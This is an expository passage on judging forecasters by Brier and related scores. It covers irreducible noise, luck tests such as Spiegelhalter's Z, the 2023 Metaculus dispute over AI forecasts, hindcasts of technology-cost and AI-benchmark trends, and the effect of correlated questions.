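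Dawid defends the other view, that a probability always depends on a body of information. He doesn't think forecasters should be judged by how well they estimate objective individual risks, partly because nobody knows those risks and partly because "there are no such things". One of his examples is Barack Obama's remark, after American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, that the evidence beforehand had made his presence there "a 55/45 situation". The people in the building knew whether bin Laden was there, so for them the noise was zero. For someone with the president's evidence, the noise was 0.2475 if 55% was the best use of that evidence.

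People who forecast the FrontierMath record just before OpenAI announced o3 were in a similar position, because some OpenAI staff already knew the model's score.

Dawid considers whether the probability would settle at some "deep" value as more information is added. He sees little evidence that it would, and hardly any way to get such evidence. As the description of a person becomes more detailed, fewer people match it, until only that person is left. Even for a coin, enough detail about the molecules of the thumb and the air might push the probability of heads to 0 or 1.

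His positive result is that information can determine the probabilities without objective chance. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass his strictest calibration test over an endless series of events, their forecasts must grow ever closer. This gives "the best forecast from this information" a definite meaning, even in a deterministic world. But it fixes the forecasts only in the long run, so it never determines the probability of any single event, and no method can guarantee forecasts that pass the test.

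Forecasts based on more information will differ from these but match them on average. Across all the days when the best forecast from basic weather records is 40%, a forecaster with better instruments will give forecasts that vary but average 40%. The insiders who gave 95% or 45% when the public forecast was 70% fit the same pattern.

On Dawid's view, noise can be irreducible only relative to stated information. A forecaster can therefore argue that the best forecast from public information on 1 January would have had an expected score of 0.18 on these questions, but not that AI progress has an inherent noise level of 0.18.

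This second view is more useful for scoring. Objective chances, if they exist, would determine how much of A's 0.225 nobody could have avoided, but no record of outcomes can reveal them. Under the information view, we ask instead whether someone who knew what A knew could have done better, and evidence can bear on that question. The score splits into error and noise in the same way whichever meaning q has.

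The analyst still has to choose the body of information. Dawid notes that a detailed one allows sharper forecasts but makes them harder to check, while a short list of characteristics gives less sharp forecasts that can be tested. For AI questions, "everything public on 1 January" is so detailed that hardly any two questions share it. "The benchmark's past scores and the time left until the deadline" covers many questions, so an analyst can estimate how well the best forecast from that information would have scored. That estimate is only an upper limit on the noise for a forecaster who had also read the news.

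## Checking whether luck could explain the score

Forecaster A's Brier score was 0.225. If her probabilities were exactly right, her expected score was 0.185. Bad luck could explain the difference if scores vary that much from one set of outcomes to another. An analyst can use the forecasts alone to calculate how much scores vary.

### The expected score and its spread

The two possible scores on a question with forecast p, (1 − p)² and p², differ by 1 − 2p. If p is the right probability, the forecaster's expected score is just the noise, p(1 − p), and the variance of her score is

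p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

This is the variance of a yes/no outcome, p(1 − p), multiplied by the square of the difference between the two possible scores.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
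| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

If the outcomes are independent, the variances of the squared errors add, though AI questions often break this assumption because one development can settle several of them. A's five forecasts of 20% contribute 0.0576 each and her five forecasts of 70% contribute 0.0336 each, for a total of 0.456. Her Brier score is the average of the ten squared errors, so its variance is 0.456/100 and its standard deviation is 0.068. Her score of 0.225 is 0.6 standard deviations above the expected 0.185. Counting every combination of outcomes gives a 31% chance that she would score 0.225 or worse even if her probabilities were perfect.

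If the forecasts are right, the variance of the score on one question is at most 1/16, which it reaches at forecasts of about 15% and 85%. The standard deviation of a Brier score over N independent questions is then at most 0.25/√N, which is 0.079 for ten questions, 0.031 for 64 and 0.008 for a thousand. This limit is useful when a source gives only a score and the number of questions.

Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score*, a blogger's guide for beginners, warns that someone who averages 0.21 can score 0.16 by luck in a competition with 30 questions. Suppose that she forecasts 30% or 70% on every question and those probabilities are correct. She has about an 8% chance of scoring below 0.16, which requires at most five of the 30 questions to go against her. In a competition with a hundred such people, around eight would score below 0.16 by luck.

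### Spiegelhalter's test

The published form of this check comes from Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*. It divides the gap between the actual and the expected score by the standard deviation:

Z = Σ (o − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²)

The numerator is the gap between the two scores, multiplied by N. If the probabilities are right and there are enough independent questions, Z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A's Z is 0.4/0.675 = 0.6, so she passes. A large positive Z means she scored worse than her probabilities implied, usually because she was overconfident. A large negative Z means she scored better, which suggests she was too cautious.

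The normal approximation is poor when there are few questions or when the forecasts are extreme. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of ten events and one of them happens. Her Z is 1.8. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a Z at least that high is 3.5%. The real chance is 18%, which is the chance that at least one of the ten events happens.

Simulation avoids the problem and works for any scoring rule. The analyst draws a random outcome for each question using the forecaster's probabilities, computes the Brier score, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated scores at least as bad as the real one estimates how often luck alone would produce such a score if the forecaster's probabilities were correct. For A, this share would be about 31%. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends resampling outcomes in this way to test calibration more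 generally.

Another common method, the bootstrap, instead estimates how much the average score would change with a different selection of questions. It draws questions at random from the real record, with repeats, and rescores each sample. Hoessly recommends reporting a bootstrap interval with every Brier score. A's ten squared errors give a standard error of 0.077, so her interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.38. It contains 0.185, the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the 0.315 she would expect if all ten events had been coin flips.

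### What a pass means

A pass means the outcomes are consistent with the forecaster's probabilities, but better probabilities may have been available. Someone who gives every question the base rate will usually pass, even though her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, applied the test to forecasts of whether published experiments would hold up when other scientists repeated them. In a set of 18 economics experiments, a prediction market scored 0.243, slightly worse than forecasting the base rate for every experiment, but passed the test with a Z of 1.5. In a set of 21 social science experiments, another market scored 0.114, far better than any of the statistical models they tried. It narrowly failed, with a Z of −2.0, because its prices were too close to 50%, even though every experiment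 that held up had a higher price than every one that didn't. Its forecasts would still have been much more useful than the first market's.

The test can also miss a bias entirely. Suppose a forecaster puts half her events at 20% and half at 80%, but all her probabilities are ten percentage points too low, so the real chances are 30% and 90%. Her probabilities imply a score of 0.16. Her real expected score is 0.01 for error plus 0.15 for noise, which is also 0.16. Her score is worse than her probabilities imply on the events she thought unlikely and better on the ones she thought likely, and the two differences cancel. Her average Z is therefore zero however many questions she answers.

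This is a serious gap for AI forecasts, because consistently underestimating progress is one of the main errors to look for. A simple remedy is to compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of events that happened. Over 100 questions, this forecaster would expect 50 events, with a standard deviation of 4, but about 60 would happen. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also helps. It sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the expected and actual number of events in each, so that errors in different groups can't cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that when researchers deliberately distorted a calibrated system's probabilities, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave stronger evidence of the fault than Spiegelhalter's.

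On the three OpenAI risk ratings from the 2025 survey, the median forecasts scored only 0.4 standard deviations worse than the forecasts themselves implied, because respondents favored the correct side on two of the three questions. The count of events gives more reason for suspicion, since the medians implied an expected 1.55 events and all three happened.

### How many questions the test needs

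Only one of the eight possible outcomes for those three ratings would have failed the test, and it had a 4% chance if the medians were right. With ten questions, the test is hardly better at catching errors. If the events A put at 20% and 70% really had chances of 40% and 80%, her Z would go above 1.96 only 12% of the time, compared with 4% if her probabilities were right. With 64 questions of the same kind, the test would catch the error about a third of the time. Catching it 80% of the time would take about 240 independent questions.

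Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. One of Pawel and Held's models predicted that about 55 of 73 psychology experiments would succeed when repeated, but only 24 did. Its Brier score was 0.394 and its Z was 10.

*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) explains that the factor 1 − 2p in Spiegelhalter's test gives the most weight to confident forecasts. The factor is zero at 50%, where the outcome can't change the Brier score. If a forecaster gave 50% to each of 100 events and all of them happened, the test couldn't detect the problem, even though only 50 were expected to happen. With no other forecasts in the record, Z would be zero divided by zero. If question writers set every threshold near the middle of what forecasters expect, most forecasts will be close to 50% and the test can barely check them.

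### The Metaculus dispute of 2023

The argument over whether Metaculus's AI forecasts were near chance depended on this kind of uncertainty. It began on 24 March 2023, when Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, compared the site's scores across topics. The community's forecast, a median that gives recent predictions more weight, scored 0.126 on all yes/no questions but 0.237 on those in the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo concluded that on AI it performed "close to random predictions". He also noted that other categories contained AI questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction, the site's own weighted forecast, scored a much better 0.168 in the "artificial intelligence" category.

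In reply to a reader, Grilo gave figures for forecasts made a year before the questions resolved, and these looked even worse. The community had scored 0.254 on AI questions and 0.145 on all questions, but only 13 AI questions had been open that long.

In April he repeated the exercise for every AI category, in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023). Metaculus published its own analysis of all its AI questions, in which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts on the yes/no questions. These are the scores over each question's lifetime:

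| Analysis | Settled questions | Community | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, "artificial intelligence" category | 46 | 0.237 | 0.168 |
| April, same category | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| April, all AI categories | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| Metaculus's reply, all AI categories | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 |

The April figures imply that the community averaged about 0.15 on the 18 questions that the narrower category left out. Those 18 questions account for the whole difference between the two sides' headline numbers.

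Metaculus also ran the simulation described above. It took the average community forecast on each of the 64 questions as the true chance, drew outcomes independently and scored the forecasts against them. Even then, the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus argued that if the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration, nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance.

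The simulation shows that sound probabilities and bad luck could have produced the score of 0.207. It doesn't show that the forecasts were better than chance, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still score near chance, as someone who says 50% for every coin flip does. Testing whether the forecasts beat chance requires comparing 0.207 with the chance score of 0.25 and allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.207.

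A simplified model, in which the community said either 25% or 75% on every question, gives a rough idea of that uncertainty. If those probabilities were right, the community's expected score over 64 questions would be 0.1875, with a standard deviation of 0.027, and it would score worse than 0.207 about 24% of the time. This is close to Metaculus's own result, so the model is probably not far off. On this model, 0.207 is 1.6 standard deviations below 0.25, and a 95% interval around it runs from about 0.15 to 0.26. The evidence that the community would keep beating a constant 50% on similar questions was therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The score of 0.237 on 46 questions was even less conclusive, because it was 0.4 standard deviations from 0.25 and 1.5 from 0.1875.

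It is easier to show that the forecasts contained some information. In the same model, a score of 0.207 means the community was on the right side of 50% on 45 or 46 of the 64 questions. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in a thousand tries. But 63.5% of the yes/no events in the "artificial intelligence" category did not happen. If that share held for all 64 questions, always leaning towards no would have been right about 41 times, so much of the community's success could have come from knowing that most of these events don't happen.

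Grilo tested this with a baseline that was available in advance. For each question, he took the earlier settled questions in the same categories and computed (yes answers + 1)/(all answers + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This baseline scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, hardly better than always saying 50%. The community's 0.210 looks better. But in the narrower category, the community scored 0.237, slightly worse than the 0.232 it would have scored by giving every question the actual share of yes answers, 36.5%, which was known only in hindsight.

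Grilo's original claim was too strong for the full set of questions, and Metaculus's reply was too confident about what 64 questions could show. The Metaculus Prediction is stronger evidence in the site's favor than the community forecast. Even its worse score, 0.182, is about 2.5 of the model's standard deviations below 0.25. Grilo later judged that the community forecast's score of 0.210 is equivalent to giving 54.2% to events that happen and 45.8% to events that don't, and that replacing 50% with such numbers would seldom change a decision.

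Metaculus's case was stronger on numeric questions, where it had 88 questions and 13,683 predictions. When Metaculus resampled the questions with the bootstrap, the community's CRPS was as bad as the even-spread baseline's in less than 0.1% of the resamples, so luck in the selection of questions does not plausibly explain the community's lead.

A later set of numeric questions gave a less favorable result. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed a prize contest commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had settled. The Metaculus Prediction had an average logarithmic score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numeric questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers gets 0. About 70% of the forecasts beat that even spread, and Prieto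 concluded that the site narrowly beat chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in 2026, reports a more recent Brier score of 0.084 for the site's community on 568 resolved yes/no questions. These questions were not specifically about AI, so the score doesn't settle the argument about AI.

### Interval forecasts

Prieto also checked calibration. If numeric forecasts are calibrated, 10% of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distributions, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the results did not differ significantly from this pattern on a standard test. But when Prieto separated the questions by topic, progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly than forecast. These opposite errors had cancelled out in the pooled test.

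Many forecasters give only a range, such as a 90% interval. The equivalent check for them is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the result. A forecaster with 30 independent questions should expect 27 of her 90% intervals to contain the answer. If each interval does have a 90% chance of containing it, there is only a 2.6% chance that 23 or fewer will. If each has only a 50% chance, the chance of 23 or fewer is more than 99%. Thirty ranges can therefore reveal gross overconfidence that 30 yes/no forecasts often can't.

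The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before any outcome was known. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, given as 90% intervals. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, compares their ranges. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a recognized programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them, so at least half had to be wrong. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0 to 100". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

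His argument is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on the questions being independent. If every reader's 90% interval had been well calibrated, on average 90% of the ranges would have contained the answer, which is impossible if no outcome could fall inside more than 50% of them. The poor coverage of the revenue ranges in the AI Digest survey is weaker evidence, because one unforeseeable jump in revenue could have put the answer outside even well-calibrated people's ranges.

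The overlap shows only that the readers as a group were overconfident. It doesn't identify which readers were, and some may have had good reasons for a narrow range that turns out to be right. Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, since a reader who always answers "0 to 100" on such questions will never miss. A proper score such as the CRPS would penalize that answer.

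## Putting bounds on the noise

The tests for luck assume a forecaster's probabilities are correct and check whether the outcomes fit them. They don't show whether somebody else with the same information could have scored much better. To judge that, an analyst needs an estimate of the noise floor. Outcomes alone can't show that the floor is above zero, so the forecasts can only put an upper bound on it.

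### Two ceilings from the forecasts

The simplest upper bound on the noise is the best score anyone achieved. A forecaster's expected score is the noise plus her error, and the error can't be negative, so nobody's expected score is below the noise. On the 64 Metaculus questions about AI, the site's weighted forecast scored 0.16 in one analysis and 0.18 in another. So the noise was probably no more than about 0.18, give or take 0.03 for luck, for people with the information available while those questions were open.

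The other ceiling uses the probabilities without scoring them. If a crowd is calibrated, its expected score is the average of p(1 − p) over its forecasts. This average overstates the noise by exactly the crowd's information loss, according to the decomposition that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give. Suppose a crowd gives 60% to 100 events, but a specialist could have told that 50 of them had an 80% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance. The ceiling is then 0.24, but the noise is only 0.20.

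Luck in the outcomes doesn't affect this second ceiling, but the ceiling can be too low if the crowd is overconfident. Forecaster A's probabilities imply noise of 0.185, but if the events she put at 20% and 70% really had chances of 40% and 80%, the noise was 0.20. Someone who answers only 0% or 100% gets a ceiling of zero on any questions. The crowd's calibration therefore needs checking on settled questions of the same kind, and luck in those outcomes affects the check.

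Both upper bounds on the noise also depend on the date. Market prices on ForecastBench became more accurate with ten more days of news, and each day's prices give an upper bound on the noise only for people who knew what traders knew that day.

### The luckiest of many forecasters

Expected scores can't fall below the noise, but actual scores can, and the person at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck. Suppose 500 people forecast 64 coin flips, so the noise is exactly 0.25, and each person picks 40% or 60% at random for each question. Their average score will be about 0.26, but the luckiest person will be on the right side of 50% about 44 times and score about 0.22. An analyst who used that top score as an upper bound on the noise would wrongly conclude that at least 0.03 of the 0.25 was avoidable.

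The remedy is to pick the best forecaster on one set of questions and score her on another. On 64 new questions, the winner's expected score is 0.26 again, which is a valid upper bound on the noise. Choosing one forecaster in advance works too.

Dominus had this problem when he tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. If every entry had been as good as the market, about 26 would have looked better in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. To keep the chance of even one false winner below 5%, the simplest correction requires a result that luck would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. No entry beat the market after his correction, so the market price's score is still the best upper bound on the noise for those questions.

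### Hindcasting the cost of technologies

A model of how a quantity changes over time can give an estimate of the noise itself, if the model is right. One way to test such a model is hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They collected 66 series and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen significantly. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks accumulate. They made forecasts from every possible starting year by assuming that the average change of the previous five years would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

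If the shocks are independent, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of changes, should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the terms are 1 and 0.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 5 and 5 for five years, and 20 and 80 for twenty. Someone who knew the true trend would have only the first term. Over long horizons, the errors in a hindcast therefore come mostly from misjudging the trend, and they overstate the noise for a forecaster with a longer record.

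The errors grew in this pattern, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched them at almost every horizon by assuming that 0.63 of each year's new shock carries over into the next year. Under this assumption, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the less predictable it was. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both on the logarithmic scale. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, with shocks nearly as large as the improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance.

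If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress should bring large surprises. But the series measure costs, and nobody knows whether benchmark scores behave the same way. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the remaining set may make progress look a little more regular than it was.

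### Hindcasting AI

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, a research non-profit. It tracks an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that the AI completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under METR's method, the time horizon doubles about every four months. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, fits four curves to the same data. All four fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the future is predictable.

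The time horizons are also estimates, and they shift with the statistical method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, an expert estimated the human time because METR had no valid timings. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A sudden leap in the series may therefore come partly from using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

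This series can't supply many more tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and the plot ended in May.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, looks far more regular. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, and their scores differ from the trend line by a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, or about one month of progress.

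But the line was drawn through those same scores. A fairer test is to draw a line through only the seven records up to October 2025 and extend it to June 2026. That line gives 160.1, and the actual record was 162.5. The miss of 2.4 points, eight months ahead, is twice the typical gap from the line through all the records.

The answer is very different if the forecast starts a few months before the reasoning models. A line through the five records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 predicts 129.8 for December 2024. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7 that month, so the line was off by 13 points after half a year. Epoch's own line for older models has the advantage of using data up to February 2025, but the top of its 90% interval for mid-December 2024 is 139.2, still below o1's score.

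An analyst who estimates the noise from the period since October 2024 assumes that no comparable change will come, but including the change provides only one example from which to judge how often such changes happen.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more systematic comparison, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. It refitted them as each new result arrived and checked their predictions up to a year ahead. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and on the fourth measure a single straight line did best. The pair benefited from hindsight, because the analysts knew which models to put on the second line. As the best of eight curves, it may also have done well partly by luck, so its errors may understate those a forecaster would have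 faced at the time.

### Where the question writer puts the threshold

A model that gives a spread of possible results also gives the noise on any yes/no question about them. Suppose the possible results follow a normal distribution around the expected value. The chance of passing a threshold depends only on how many standard deviations away it is:

| Threshold above the expected value | Chance of passing it | Noise |
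|---|---|---|
| At the expected value | 50% | 0.25 |
| Half a standard deviation | 30.9% | 0.213 |
| One standard deviation | 15.9% | 0.133 |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.022 |

Thresholds below the expected value give the same noise, with the chances reversed.

Farmer and Lafond's model implies about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. A question about whether that will happen has a noise floor of 0.0475. Their central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, and a question about whether the price will be below that has a floor of 0.25, even though the uncertainty about solar prices is the same in both cases.

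Epoch's 90% interval for a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026 runs from 166.2 to 176.3. A question about whether such a model will pass 171, near the middle, has a noise floor of about 0.25. A question about whether it will pass 176.3 has a floor of 0.0475. Even if AI progress is very unpredictable, a set of AI questions can have a low floor because the writer chose thresholds that are very likely or very unlikely to be passed.

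These floors are only as accurate as the estimated spread, and Epoch's interval is probably too narrow. Epoch's method treats each record as scatter around a fixed straight line, so one surprise doesn't shift the records that follow it. In Farmer and Lafond's model, every surprise persists, which makes errors grow faster.

Assuming too narrow a spread is most harmful for questions about unlikely results. Suppose the real average squared error is twice what the analyst assumed, as it was for the technologies when Farmer and Lafond treated the shocks as independent. A threshold that she places two standard deviations from the expected value is then only 1.4 away. The noise there is 0.072, more than three times her estimate of 0.022. For a threshold at the expected value, the noise is 0.25 whether or not she has the spread right.

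Another drawback of low-noise questions is that they reveal little about the forecaster. If she puts the expected value half a standard deviation too low, her error adds 0.037 to her expected score on a question whose threshold is the true expected value. If the threshold is two standard deviations higher, the same error makes her say 0.6% instead of 2.3%, which adds only 0.0003.

Asking forecasters for a whole distribution avoids having to choose a threshold. The lowest possible expected CRPS is the noise summed over all thresholds, which is 0.56 times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the Epoch index at the end of 2026 is about 3 points, roughly what the interval implies, even an ideal forecaster should expect a CRPS of about 1.7 points.

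### Running the world more than once

Reruns would let us measure the noise more directly, and researchers in a few fields have come close to running them. In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, about 14,000 people listened to 48 songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

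The worlds started identical but ended with different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the other songs' results varied widely. If a song reached the top ten in two worlds out of eight, the best forecast for a ninth would be roughly 25%, with noise of about 0.19, even for someone who knew everything about the song and the audience. This is evidence for a floor above zero, and no list of scores can provide such evidence. The floor applies to forecasts made at the start, because early downloads would soon make a world's outcome easier to predict.

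Other large studies have only looked for the best achievable forecast. In 2016 Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, and their best models explained less than half of the variation. In 2020 Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about several thousand families to predict how the children and their households were doing when the children were 15. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The organizers scored the entries on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, so lucky fits to the data don't explain the result. The error of the best entries is an upper bound on the noise, but the contest gives no lower bound, since the data may have left out whatever mattered most.

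We can observe only one history of AI progress. The closest equivalent to Music Lab's parallel worlds would be separate research communities that started from the same knowledge, but today's labs copy one another too quickly to count as separate.

### The argument between Reeves and Alexander

In 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Reeves and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about how close forecasters already are to the floor. Reeves's case rests on *Prediction Without Markets*, an older study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues that compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting and film events. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than the models' on sports and 6% smaller on films. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that most things people want to predict are like this, and that even a superintelligence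 could hardly improve on very simple rules. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages look small because of what the study compared. On sports, the market's gain over the model was half as large as the gain from using the teams' win-loss records at all. Leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain. On films, the simple model already used the number of screens each film would open on and how often people had searched for it.

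Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about sports. They rescored only the games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, which were 37% of the total. The better of two markets missed the margin of victory by 13.0 points and the win-loss model missed it by 13.5, so the market's advantage was still under 4%. Alexander was not persuaded, because forecasts of world events show a much larger gain. He estimates that sports markets improve the Brier score by 0.04 over always saying 50%. Professional forecasters improved it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical.

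If always saying 50% scores 0.25, the markets scored about 0.21 and the professionals about 0.12. Each score is an upper bound on the noise in that set of questions. As Alexander says, Reeves's sports figures therefore don't carry over directly to geopolitics. But the scores don't show that the professionals have more room to improve, because a large gain over 50% can come from easy questions, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Anyone can get most of the available points on that question.

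He uses three analogies to estimate how much room for improvement is left. An AI might improve on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models, as much as one elite forecasting team improved on ordinary superforecasters, or as much as chess programs improved on grandmasters. For events that a market puts at 50% and that then happen, he estimates that the AI would have given an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%. A calibrated forecaster's average probability for what happens is 1 minus twice her expected Brier score, so his figures imply expected scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19 on questions where the market expects 0.25.

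These are guesses by analogy, and Alexander calls some of the arithmetic behind them napkin math. But the floor could matter a lot, since even in his most optimistic case, noise makes up about three quarters of the market's score on evenly balanced questions.

Alexander suspects that some questions about AI have hardly any noise. He suggests that somebody who understood AI and economics perfectly might know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Even if he is right, the floor is much higher for a forecaster with today's public knowledge, and her score should be judged against that higher floor. Better AI forecasters could help to locate it, and Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. If AI systems get much lower Brier scores than the best people on the same questions with the same information, the people were well above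 the floor. If the AI systems' scores level off, the floor may be near, or the systems may share a blind spot with the people they learned from.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts can disagree widely about the future even when it is predictable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts on AI every month and measured how much they disagreed. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

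The survey collected a range from each expert as well as a central forecast. Pooling all the ranges gives one wide distribution, and its variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Across the panel's questions, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Neither half measures noise, because an expert's own uncertainty includes things she doesn't know but others do, and it may be too wide or too narrow. Experts can also disagree widely about something already settled, or agree completely on the odds of a coin flip even though its outcome is random.

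A survey of US economic forecasts, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, shows the difference. For the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement accounted for 62% of the variance among AI experts but only 26% among superforecasters. Both groups were forecasting the same number, so the noise, given public information, was the same for both, and the split depended on who was in the panel.

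The average score of a panel's members equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance between their forecasts. The average forecast can't have an expected score below the noise, so the variance is a lower limit on the members' average error, which is the part of their expected score above the noise. This limit can be calculated before anyone knows the outcome. If half of a panel gives an event a 20% chance and the other half gives it 80%, the limit is 0.09, whatever the event's true chance.

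## Allowing for shocks that hit many questions at once

A new training method that makes AI models better at mathematics usually makes them better at programming too, and raises the revenue of the companies that sell them. One advance therefore affects the outcomes of questions about benchmarks, revenue and dates together. The luck test treated each outcome as independent evidence, so it makes a score on AI questions look more informative than it is.

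OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the records on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so two of the AI Digest survey's five benchmark questions moved on the same day. Epoch AI notes that performance on the five benchmarks is quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. But the questions don't always move together. The best RE-Bench score hardly changed when o3 came out, and public concern about technology barely rose in a year when AI revenue grew almost fivefold.

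### The effective number of questions

Suppose a forecaster's scores on n questions all have the same variance, and the average correlation between pairs of scores is ρ. The variance of her Brier score is then the variance for independent questions multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Her n questions determine her average score only as precisely as a smaller number of independent questions would:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

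With 64 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this is 64/7.3, or about 9.

| Average correlation between scores | 64 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 28 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The effective number of questions never exceeds 1/ρ, however many are asked. If the correlation is 0.1, the limit is 10, so adding 900 more questions about the same year of AI progress gains almost nothing.

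Weather forecasters met this problem early, because today's weather resembles yesterday's. *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* (Jarman and Smith, 2018) reports that Wilks showed in 2010 that such dependence leads analysts to credit forecasts with skill too readily, and that he derived corrections for Brier scores. Jarman and Smith also used a logarithmic score to evaluate 128 successive forecasts of a simulated chaotic system. Averages over 16 successive forecasts had a variance of 0.15, but only 0.05 after the order was shuffled. Sixteen forecasts in a row therefore gave about as much information as five independent ones. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) reports that the conventional formulas also understate the uncertainty of Brier scores in macroeconomics.

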